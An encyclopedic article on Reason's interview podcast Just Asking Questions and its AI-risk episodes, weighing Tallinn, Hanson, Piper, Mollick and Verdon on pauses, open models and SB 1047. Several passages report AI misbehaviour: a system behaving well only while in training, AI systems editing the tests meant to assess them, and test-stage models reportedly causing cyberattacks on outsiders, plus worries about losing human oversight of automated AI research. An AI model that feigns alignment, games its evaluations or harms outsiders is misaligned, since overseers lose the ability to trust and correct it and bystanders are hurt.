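# Just Asking Questions, Reason's interview podcast, on AI risk and regulation

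## The podcast, its AI episodes and its audience

Just Asking Questions was a weekly interview podcast from Reason, an American libertarian magazine and video producer. It ran from December 2023 to September 2025. Zach Weissmueller and Liz Wolfe hosted it and John Osterhoudt produced it. Its publisher was the Reason Foundation, a non-profit research and educational organisation in Los Angeles that also publishes the magazine. Most episodes dealt with American politics, economics or culture, and artificial intelligence (AI) was an occasional subject. Three episodes were mainly about AI. Their guests were Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor; Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of the computing company Extropic; and Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox.

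Libertarianism is the political view that individual liberty comes first and that state power needs strong justification. On its page for the show, Reason described the hosts as "skeptics of unexamined power" who wanted to know which questions to start asking. The description names the government and the media as institutions with something to hide. It does not mention private companies, which hold a good deal of the power over AI.

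### From livestream to podcast

The podcast began as an experiment in weekly livestreams on Reason's YouTube channel, as the magazine's editor at large, Nick Gillespie, recalled in *'You Have the Best Videos Anywhere Online'* (2023). In June 2023 Gillespie and Weissmueller questioned Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then running for president, for 90 minutes on vaccines, foreign policy, bitcoin and gun control. Wolfe, an associate editor, became Weissmueller's regular co-host later that year. On The Reason Livestream, as the show was then called, the two interviewed Senator Rand Paul about the origins of COVID and the economist Russ Roberts about life in Israel after the attacks of 7 October. The livestream also hosted a debate on pausing AI research between Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the economist Robin Hanson, but it predates the podcast and so should not be counted among its episodes.

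Chartable, a podcast-tracking service, lists the first full episode of *Just Asking Questions* on 7 December 2023. Some directories date the podcast from 1 December, when a trailer was released. In its launch post, Reason described long conversations, each on one topic for an hour or more, with data and media clips on hand. New episodes went up on YouTube on Thursdays at 1 p.m. Eastern and reached the podcast feed the next day. Reason also used the name as a catchphrase, introducing an episode with a question ("Where's artificial intelligence headed in Trump's America?") followed by "Just asking questions." Near the end of an interview, the hosts often asked what question more people should be asking.

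The first guest was Dave Smith, a podcaster who had led a faction called the Mises Caucus in its takeover of the Libertarian Party. In the condensed transcript in Reason's *Dave Smith*, the three people present each define a libertarian differently. Smith based his definition on self-ownership, private property and the non-aggression principle, the rule that nobody may start the use of force. From these he concluded that private citizens who appointed themselves to regulate other people's businesses would be a gang, and that voting does not change the morality of the act. Weissmueller called libertarians "extreme skeptics of state power". He shared Smith's belief in self-ownership, but his own reason for opposing monopolies, the worst of which he blamed on governments, was that experiment and competition produce progress. Wolfe said libertarians do not look to government to solve their problems,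 and ask of any policy what incentives it creates and what could go wrong.

The three then argued over how far to take this. Smith asked why law, courts and police should be monopolies if monopolies do everything else badly. Weissmueller answered that nobody yet knows whether a society without a legitimate monopoly on violence would be stable, and Wolfe defended the US Constitution as a decent, imperfect restraint on the state. Smith's principle is a reason to reject almost any AI licensing or safety regime without first examining the danger. The hosts' positions leave more room for argument because they depend largely on what a given rule would do and what would happen without it.

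The last episode appeared on 18 September 2025. Its guest was the writer Freddie deBoer, whom Reason introduced as "a proud man of the left", and its subject was the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In the accompanying text, *Freddie deBoer* (2025), Reason did not explain why the show was ending. It wrote only that a sincere conversation across an ideological divide felt like an appropriate last episode, and it directed listeners to the hosts' closing statements at the end of the recording. Wolfe continued with the magazine's weekday newsletter. Weissmueller kept making documentaries, video essays and interviews, and his Reason staff page lists a May 2026 video on training AI systems to respect liberty.

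### The AI episodes

The *Just Asking Questions* feed holds 97 items, according to both its Apple Podcasts listing and its profile on Pod Engine, an independent analytics service. One is the trailer, and the other 96 are episodes. They came out over about 93 weeks, so the show kept to its weekly schedule and occasionally added an extra episode.

Going by Reason's titles and descriptions, three of those programmes, or about 3%, were mainly about AI. The subject may well have come up in others whose descriptions don't mention it.

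Newcomers need two terms to follow the guests' disagreements. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. A person can expect AGI soon and think the risk is small, or expect it much later and think the risk is large.

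Mollick came first, on 4 April 2024. He teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and had just published *Co-Intelligence*, a book about living and working with AI. The timecodes in Reason's *Ethan Mollick* show that the conversation was mostly about present uses of AI: why a chatbot works better with a personality, how AI breaks jobs into parts, whether it could replace therapists, who owns a person's likeness, and why The New York Times was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over copyright. The last entry, on four possible futures with AI, starts at an hour and eleven minutes. The description also lists "doomsday" and whether regulation is necessary or even possible as topics.

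Verdon followed on 19 December 2024. He is better known online as Based Beff Jezos, the name he used to promote faster development of AI. In the title, Reason asked the episode's main question, whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the constitutional right to bear arms. The episode also covered AI safety, decentralisation and Extropic's analogue computing.

Kelsey Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Reason's *Kelsey Piper* (2025), the hosts wanted to discuss how two speeches on AI differed. Kamala Harris, as vice president, had called for guardrails on AI in London in November 2023, and her successor J.D. Vance had argued in Paris in February 2025 for "AI opportunity" in place of "AI safety". The hosts recorded the interview on 13 February 2025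 and released it on 20 March, when Reason added a note that newer models had made some of its claims out of date.

The chapter list for that episode shows roughly how the time was divided. The chapter on the risk of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, lasts three minutes, while the one on work and mass unemployment lasts nearly thirteen. Chapter titles are an imprecise guide to content, and an earlier six-minute section on the "reckless pace" of AI development probably overlaps with the superintelligence chapter. Still, three minutes under that heading is not much for a long interview with a writer known for taking AI risk seriously.

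The three AI episodes are also unevenly spaced. More than eight months passed between the Mollick and Verdon episodes. In that time, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It was the most contested AI bill in the country at the time, but no episode description from those months on Reason's archive pages mentions it. After the Piper episode, the show ran for another six months without making AI a main subject again.

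Two other episodes touched on AI. On 29 February 2024, Bryan Johnson talked about longevity and AI. Johnson made his fortune by selling the payments company Braintree to PayPal for $800 million, then began experimenting on his own body to slow ageing. In the summer of 2025, Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst and a scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed Palantir, whose data-analysis software government agencies use, and a new national database under the Trump administration. His episode, "How to 'Tyranny-Proof' America", treated the technology as an instrument of state surveillance. Libertarian hosts are quickest to see that kind of danger, which differs from the risk of a machine that nobody controls.

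Three other episodes covered technology, but their descriptions don't mention AI. Byrne Hobart, a finance and tech writer, argued that bubbles are good, Isabelle Boemeke talked about a revival of nuclear power, and Nic Carter talked about cryptocurrency in the 2024 election.

The show's other guests varied widely, and a fair number were not libertarians. Politicians included Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who came on to discuss the war powers resolution the two had sponsored together. Some guests came to argue with the hosts' philosophy. Mike Solana, editor in chief of the online publication Pirate Wires, criticized libertarianism in an episode that Chartable dates to 6 June 2024. Michael Brendan Dougherty of National Review explained where conservatives and libertarians disagree on immigration, and the Catholic apologist Trent Horn compared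 libertarianism with his church's social teaching. By contrast, PodM8, another podcast directory, lists the economics blogger Noah Smith's episode of 15 May 2025 under the title "I Owe Libertarians an Apology". Inviting Piper, who did not share Reason's politics, was therefore ordinary practice for the show.

### Audience

There is little public evidence of the audience's size. As of 15 September 2025, the directory Pod Engine gave the show an average of 4.1 stars out of five from 216 ratings, combining 4.0 from 117 ratings on Apple Podcasts in the United States with 4.2 from 99 on Spotify. Rephonic's *Just Asking Questions*, an undated directory page compiled after the final episode, lists an average of 4.0 from 201 ratings. It also ranks the show 105th in Apple's daily news podcast chart for the United States, 120th in Canada's and 82nd in Israel's.

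Star ratings reflect how much the people who left them liked the show. They do not measure how many people listened or whether the show influenced policy. A chart position ranks a podcast against others in its category at one moment and does not show the number of listeners either. Rephonic estimates listeners per episode, but only paying customers can see the estimates. According to its summary of written reviews, listeners praised the guests and Weissmueller's interviewing but were divided over Wolfe, whom some found too confrontational.

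Pod Engine's profile also lists 441,702,604 YouTube views, which almost certainly cover Reason's whole YouTube channel, not just the podcast. The channel had 432.6 million views and 1.18 million subscribers on 12 May 2025, according to *ReasonTV YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), a page from vidIQ, which sells analytics to video makers. At the growth rate vidIQ recorded that spring, the channel would have passed 441.7 million views around mid-June, so either growth slowed over the summer or Pod Engine's number was a few months old by September.

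Pod Engine's view count also seems too high to be for the podcast alone, since its 96 programmes would have needed to average about 4.6 million views each. Reason's channel already had more than 297 million views when Gillespie wrote about it on 30 November 2023, a week before the first episode. The channel gained about 145 million more between then and Pod Engine's count, but those include views of documentaries, comedy songs and the rest of Reason's output, which averaged 39 YouTube videos a month in 2023.

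Reason's *Introducing the Just Asking Questions YouTube Channel* announced the podcast's own channel around November 2024. An unofficial mirror of YouTube has an undated copy of the channel page for Reason's *Just Asking Questions*, with 9,020 subscribers. If that is right, the show's channel had less than 1% of the main channel's following. Even if accurate, the count is an imperfect measure of the show's audience. It leaves out people who watched on the main channel, where the show spent its first year and Mollick's interview appeared, or who listened to the audio. It also includes subscribers who watched nothing after subscribing.

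The magazine's overall numbers are much bigger. In a December 2024 fundraising appeal, Reason (2024) reported that its videos got 9.2 million views a month across Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and that about two-thirds of the audience was under 35. Most of the recent growth had come from vertical clips made for phones. One 60-second video, on how to stop a car from spying on its driver, had over 13 million views. These totals are a poor guide to how many people stayed for an hour or more of conversation about AI. None of the directories publishes views for single episodes, so it is also unclear whether Mollick, Verdon or Piper drew a larger audience than the show's usual guests.

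## Guests who warned of AI risk: Jaan Tallinn and Kelsey Piper

In the May 2023 livestream debate, Weissmueller questioned Jaan Tallinn, who wanted AI labs to pause their largest projects, and Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who opposed a pause. Reason's page for the audio version, *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, gives each man's position in a sentence or two. The fuller arguments below come from a podcast interview with Tallinn and two essays by Hanson, all from April 2023, not from the livestream.

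### The pause letter

The debate was about the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Tallinn co-founded the institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one.

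Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and a very high bar for a technology whose makers could not explain its inner workings. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Politicians had also started to act. Reason noted in its livestream announcement, *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss regulation.

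The proposal was narrower than a ban on AI. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that companies could keep selling existing systems and that most research could continue. It suggested defining "more powerful" by the total computation used in a training run. The institute also cited the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is only partly apt, because most of those biologists were academics, while the AI labs were commercial rivals. The institute itself thought competitive pressure kept the labs from pausing.

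### Tallinn's case

Tallinn set out his reasoning in Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a long interview from 13 April 2023. He began by saying that chimpanzees do not decide what happens on Earth because humans, a more capable species, do. He argued that AI will probably not stop at the human level, and that it only has to be very competent, not conscious, to take control away from people.

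Tallinn then compared how developers make these systems now with how programmers worked in the 1980s. Programmers then interviewed experts and wrote their rules into software by hand, so they knew what they had built. Developers now train systems on enormous amounts of data and find out afterwards what they have made, a method Tallinn called "summon and tame". They can select a system for how it behaves, but many motives could produce the same good behaviour. In the worst case, a system recognises that it is in training and behaves well only until training ends.

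When asked which threshold worried him, Tallinn named AI development. He said that once AI systems are better than any human researcher at building new AI systems, the most capable things on the planet will appear without human help and perhaps without anyone consulting a human.

He also estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a training run carried a 1 to 50% chance of a disaster that ends human life. Labs were making such an increase every six to 18 months. He took the geometric mean of his range, about 7%, and concluded that after five or six more increases humanity would be "more likely dead than not".

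Tallinn's arithmetic is wrong. A 7% risk taken six times gives about a 35% chance of disaster, and the chance doesn't pass one half until the tenth time. A 35% chance of extinction would still justify much more than a six-month delay. The bigger problem is that his range is so wide. Six steps at 1% give a total risk of about 6%, six steps at 50% give more than 98%, and Tallinn had no method for determining where the true figure lies between them. Humanity's survival to late 2026 is evidence against the top of his range but hardly against the middle, because people would survive three steps at 50% only one time in eight, but three steps at 7% about four times in five.

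Tallinn admitted that the six-month figure for the pause went in and out of the drafts. It stayed because a short pause would prove that a pause was possible. If labs refused to stop indefinitely, people could say that they would have accepted six months, and a six-month proposal would remove that excuse. He had also noticed that lab leaders often said caution would be needed at some point without saying when.

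Tallinn thought governments could enforce limits because the largest training runs need so much energy and hardware that only a few organisations can carry them out. Nuclear controls similarly rely on uranium enrichment being conspicuous. This was the most practical part of his case, but it would weaken with time, because he expected ten or more organisations to be capable of such runs within two years. He also criticised companies he had funded. He was an investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board, and he said that if reports of its fundraising plans were accurate, they were strong evidence of a race that would get people killed.

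### Hanson's reply

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson began his answer with the audiences he had met in four decades as a futurist. He wrote that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They ordinarily dismiss such descriptions as science fiction. In his view, chatbots made that harder in 2023, so people suddenly wanted regulation.

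Hanson then argued that the future would not share our values, with or without AI. He said human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expected that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. Our descendants would therefore hold values foreign to ours, possibly while we were still alive and weaker than them. He asked why it should matter so much whether those descendants are made of metal or flesh.

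He used nuclear power as an example of what people lose through fear. Fifty years earlier, he wrote, the public thought it had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear future and "basically voted no". He believed people would have voted against most other big changes too if they had foreseen them, and he worried that a vote to stop AI would be followed by votes against whatever came next.

This argument has some merit, because a society that turns down a technology never sees the benefits it gave up and so has little chance to notice the mistake. But Hanson explains how people come to be afraid, and people can fear something for poor reasons even when it is dangerous. A nuclear accident also leaves survivors who can learn from it, and Tallinn doubted that an AI disaster would. One reader objected under the post that many people worried about AI welcome new technology in general. Tallinn seems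 to be one of them, since he helped build Skype and had invested in nearly 180 start-ups.

Many AI researchers, who knew the technology before ChatGPT, share the worry. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher, though they could be wrong.

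Another weakness of the argument from cultural change is that it can support the opposite conclusion. If fast change makes our successors dangerous to us, we have reason to fear both kinds. Hanson partly conceded this when he wrote that a peaceful retirement for older minds was "far from assured".

He made a better case in a 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* He argued that most innovation comes in small steps and that many competing organisations supply AI. They test their systems closely because they are liable for damage and embarrassed by failures. When a system misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its makers and their customers, so the worst failures would resemble a manager stealing from a firm's owners. Where outsiders might suffer more, he was willing to extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He also proposed an insurance policy against sudden mass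 unemployment, which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets only if AI took most jobs.

All of this depends on failures staying small and not reaching outsiders. Events in summer 2026 cast some doubt on that premise. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) recounts how badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models involved. The victims were outsiders, and the misbehaviour happened during the testing that Hanson counted on to catch it. The attacks still fell well short of the disaster Tallinn had in mind, and a supporter of Hanson could fairly reply that they call for the liability rules he suggested.

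### Piper on the podcast

By the time Kelsey Piper appeared on *Just Asking Questions*, the federal government had changed direction on AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. Vance gave his Paris speech on 11 February, two days before the hosts recorded the interview with Piper.

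In its notes for the episode, Reason summarised Vance's speech as a call for deregulation, American leadership and free speech, with criticism of "excessive" European rules such as the Digital Markets Act. It described Harris's London speech as almost the exact opposite, which slightly overstates the contrast. Harris wanted guardrails, but she also rejected the idea that a government must choose between protecting the public and advancing innovation. And the Digital Markets Act is a competition law for large online platforms, so some of what Vance attacked had little to do with AI safety.

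The notes list the subjects of the conversation but not which measures Piper favoured, where Weissmueller and Wolfe pressed her, or what the three agreed on. Reason wrote that it had invited her because she had shown herself to be knowledgeable and reasonable, which suggests that the hosts had not chosen her in order to discredit her.

The first ten minutes or so covered the two speeches and the shift in policy. A chapter on the pace of development followed, then nearly nine minutes on government oversight and protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. Piper knew the second subject from her own work for Vox, where she reported in May 2024 that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after her story. Whistleblower protection is a more modest measure than a pause, since a company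 can still build what it likes but cannot silence employees who see something dangerous. Transparency, which the hosts discussed later for about four minutes together with national security, is also more modest than a pause, and neither measure requires a regulator to approve a model in advance.

China got more time than any other subject, nearly 16 minutes over two chapters. One was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had come close to OpenAI's best reasoning model that January, reportedly at low cost. In April 2023 Tallinn had said that China did not seem to be in the race, at least not as intensely as the American labs, and the Future of Life Institute had argued that six months was too short for another country to catch up. DeepSeek made both answers look dated, because a pause by American labs alone hurts them more when a rival is only a few months behind. Tallinn had partly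 allowed for this, because he thought that over two years or longer any limits would need international agreements.

The next chapters covered superintelligence and jobs. For background, Reason linked two of Piper's Vox articles, one on different ways of understanding AI and its risks and one titled "It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting". In the five weeks between the interview's recording and release, xAI launched Grok 3, Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI launched GPT-4.5. Reason included a note about outdated claims but left the recording unedited because the conversation was mostly about long-term trends.

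### Piper's views since

Piper now writes for The Argument, an online magazine, and some of her claims are old enough to test. The one in that Vox title has held up, and not only because new releases come so quickly. By September 2026 she could write that AI systems sometimes edit the tests meant to assess them, without being asked to. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (December 2025), Piper argued that AI was not slowing down, and it has not slowed down in 2026. Later that month, in *AI predictions for 2026* (2025), she forecast that AI would transform the digital world while leaving daily life basically the same. The first half fits the AI companies themselves very well. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Whether the second half is right depends a lot on whose daily life is meant.

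Piper's position in 2026 is more alarmed than the episode's title, "A Reasonable Approach to AI", suggests. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that governments should regulate the leading labs because they intend to hand AI research over to AI, the threshold Tallinn named in 2023. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic writes that it already delegates a growing share of development to its systems. Piper reasons that there will be too few people to watch all the automated researchers, so the humans in charge will read reports written by AI systems about work done by AI systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

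Piper's evidence about what the labs intend is strong, because it consists largely of their own statements. She is less careful about dates. She describes the labs' plan as one for "next spring", but the OpenAI target she quotes is a year later. Her conclusion that people will lose meaningful oversight also depends on nobody finding a reliable way to use some AI systems to check others. Tallinn called this an open research question in 2023, and the summer's cyberattacks give little reason to assume that the labs have since answered it.

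Piper is also convinced that the public does not know about the plan and would try to stop it if it did. Hanson made nearly the same prediction in 2023, when he wrote that people who saw the future clearly might well vote to halt it. He was warning about voters, while Piper is trying to tell the public about the plan.

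## Guests who were optimistic about AI: Ethan Mollick and Guillaume Verdon

Mollick and Verdon were both hopeful about AI, but for different reasons. Mollick thought people could learn to use it well. Verdon wanted it to spread quickly and thought the main danger was that too few people would own it. Reason's notes for the two episodes give the topics and timings but little of what either man argued, so the arguments below come from Mollick's book and other interviews, and from what Verdon wrote and said elsewhere between 2022 and 2026.

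### Mollick on working with AI

An early chapter of the 86-minute Mollick interview is titled "No one knows why ChatGPT is so good". Mollick thought this ignorance meant that people had to learn what AI could do by using it, while Tallinn took it as a reason to pause.

His advice to treat a chatbot like a person follows from this. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, so telling it to act as a sceptical editor or a patient tutor changes which answers are likely, and usually makes them less generic. Mollick did not think a chatbot was a person, and in *Co-Intelligence* he warned that talking about AI in human terms can mislead people. The hosts gave the example of a New York Times reporter's 2023 conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, in which it professed its love for him.

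The hosts then spent about six minutes on the claim that AI will "decompose" jobs. A job consists of many tasks, and AI may do some well and others badly. Mollick had evidence from a 2023 experiment he helped run with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The experiment supports the claim about tasks but is weak evidence about employment, because a firm whose staff work faster may decide it needs fewer of them. AI can also now do many tasks that it couldn't do in 2023.

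The middle of the interview was about ownership and trust. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they trained models on millions of its articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce some almost word for word. OpenAI replied that such training was fair use. Deepfakes, meaning realistic fake recordings of real people, raised the related question of whether people have a right to their own image. Such a right is awkward for libertarians because it protects a person's control over their identity by limiting what others may publish. On truth-seeking, Reason linked a study estimating that chatbots had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences.

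The interview closed with four possible futures for AI. *Co-Intelligence* also describes four: AI stops improving, improves slowly, improves exponentially, or surpasses people altogether. Mollick considered the middle two more likely than the last. He thought even the first would bring upheaval. In March 2024 he told the podcast Coaching for Leaders (2024) that society would need another five to ten years to absorb AI even if it never improved. AI has since improved fast enough to rule out the first future and make the second look doubtful.

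Mollick thought AI's "apocalyptic" capabilities were overrated but wanted government to set clear regulatory guidelines, according to Penn Today's *Five questions for Ethan Mollick*. When he appeared on WBUR (2025), the host summed up his message as "Just calm down", because people can still choose how to bring AI into their lives. She added that, in his view, the faster people make that choice, the less likely the frightening futures become.

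That is sensible advice about work, schools and therapy. But it doesn't really address Tallinn's and Piper's worry about what a few labs build, because a teacher who uses chatbots wisely has no say in whether OpenAI automates its research.

### Effective accelerationism

Verdon came to AI from physics. He worked on quantum computing at Google before co-founding Extropic, which had received about $14 million in seed funding to develop a new kind of AI chip, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was behind the Based Beff Jezos account.

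Verdon co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want companies and individuals to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, without central control. The name is a play on effective altruism, which Verdon blamed for much of the fear of AI.

Verdon and a co-founder known as Bayeslord set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They began with the physicist Jeremy England's work on how life could arise from lifeless matter. Matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. Entropy is roughly a measure of how spread out and unusable energy has become. Living things take in usable energy and produce far more entropy than a rock of the same mass. Verdon and Bayeslord argued that evolution selects for organisms that do this well,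 intelligence helps them find more energy, and capitalism moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They concluded that people should speed the process up, and called this following the "will of the universe".

The physics supports much less than that. The result they cite compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

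Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. The formula explains why a dropped glass shatters and the pieces never jump back together. Nobody can use it to show that a bigger civilisation, which uses more energy, is more likely than a smaller one, because the likelihood also depends on where matter starts and which paths are open to it.

Even if growth were likely, it might not be good. A reader illustrated this in a comment on the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. An argument that moves from what tends to happen to what people ought to do needs a premise about what is worth having.

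Verdon argued in a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will survive, so it is better to aim for survival directly and measure progress by the free energy a civilisation captures. Many people would reject this value judgement, because a civilisation of machines with no humans left could score higher than ours. Verdon and Bayeslord accepted this possibility in 2022 when they wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

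Verdon's case against central control is an old free-market argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He argues that no authority knows enough to plan a technology's path, so many independent attempts will find better ones. He supports this with a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Hsu, who broadly agreed with him, suggested that people worried about AI would accept plenty of variation as long as the risk to humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because preventing extreme outcomes also prevents great inventions. But selection requires survivors, so it can't produce any improvement after an extinction.

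He was also inconsistent about prediction, since his objection to the pessimists' estimates should apply to his own. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), he refused to estimate the probability that AI kills most people, saying the world is too chaotic for such forecasts. He then called authoritarian control of AI much more likely than the scenarios that "doomers" describe, and said physics shows the future will statistically be better.

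He proposed a more modest alternative to regulation, telling Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers would then demand reliable products and independent audits. This is close to Hanson's position and has the same weakness, since a company cannot pay for damage on the scale of a pandemic.

Verdon also has money at stake. Extropic wants to make AI cheap enough to run almost anywhere, so rules on who may own powerful AI would shrink its market. He conceded on Manifold that he was biased about physics-based computing. His financial interest gives him little reason to look for weak points in his argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

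### A "Second Amendment for AI"

The Verdon episode takes its title from a chapter that lasts less than three minutes. The hosts and Verdon spent twelve minutes on why open-source AI needs no regulation and eighteen on an arms race with China. Open-source AI here means models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

His argument, pieced together from the Fridman and Manifold interviews, has three premises:

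1. A government or company with much better AI than everyone else could dominate them.
2. If many people have capable AI, nobody has that much of an advantage.
3. Open models are the main way for ordinary people to get it.

Verdon concluded that governments should leave open models alone and that the law should protect people's right to own AI and the computers that run it. He told Manifold that he wanted "a Second Amendment for AI compute" and an extension of the First Amendment to "synthetic speech". He thought the gap in computing power should be smaller, though he did not think everyone needed a supercomputer in the basement.

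Events in 2026 strengthened the first premise. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* recounts that the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow unrestricted use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Verdon had warned about this sort of pressure. But Anthropic could refuse only because it controlled its models. If they had been open, the department could have downloaded them and ignored the company's objections.

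The second premise is weaker. A farmer's musket in 1791 was much like a soldier's, but a model downloaded to a home computer is much less powerful than thousands of copies running in a data centre. Open models give people the software but not the computing power. Verdon knows this, which is why he asks for a right to compute and is trying to build cheaper chips.

Others have since used the analogy for different purposes. In *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025), Katherine Boyle, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the Second Amendment is the only amendment that explicitly grants Americans a specific technology. Unlike Verdon, who wants private AI as a check on the state, Boyle wants private technology firms to arm the state and serve national defence. She notes that the Pentagon bought 72% of all integrated circuits in 1965.

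The gun-rights group Open Source Defense is closer to Verdon. Its *OSD 384* (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous and argues that the Second Amendment therefore fits AI better than the First, because the Second rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be decentralised. Its main evidence is the internet, which grew with little regulation and did more good than harm, but one example is weak support for a rule about all dangerous technologies.

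The First Amendment provides a stronger legal argument against limits on AI than the Second does. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* (2023) cites federal appeals courts that have treated computer code as protected expression. A cap on AI computing might therefore be unconstitutional if it limited what people could write or draw with AI, though using AI to steer a driverless car would probably not count as speech. No comparable rulings treat AI models as arms, so the "Second Amendment for AI" is best read as a proposal for new protection.

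### SB 1047 and open models

Reason's notes for the Verdon episode link to Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the bill that came closest to testing the argument. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, assess risks and be able to shut a model down. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Gluck (2024) gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples.

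Supporters denied that this would end open-source AI. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* they explained that a company could still open-source a covered model if it had tested the model and reasonably concluded that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. An analysis for the California State Assembly added that the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer controls, so downloaded copies would have no kill switch.

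This reassured hobbyists more than it should have. None of them spends $100 million on training, but they depend on companies such as Meta to release models that cost a great deal to train. A company can patch or withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. Since the bill's ban also covered modified versions, a cautious company might have kept its best model closed.

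Verdon can take little comfort from Newsom's reasons for the veto. In the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. If the first objection is right, it supports rules for smaller models too, including ones that people can run at home. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom also announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards.

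California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main requirements are that large developers publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports.

### Attackers and defenders

The obvious objection to arming everyone with AI is that one person with a gun can kill dozens of people, but one person with a model that helped them design a pathogen might kill millions. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who opposed SB 1047, told Robert Wiblin that the use of AI for bioweapon research is "a real threat model, obviously".

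American gun law already draws lines of this kind. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld the right to keep a handgun at home but accepted bans on "dangerous and unusual weapons". There is no constitutional right to own nerve gas, for example. So even someone who accepts the analogy has to decide whether a particular model is more like a handgun or nerve gas, and the answer may change with each new model. A similar test case, open-source designs for F-16 fighter jets, appears in the chapter list of *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, Verdon's debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy.

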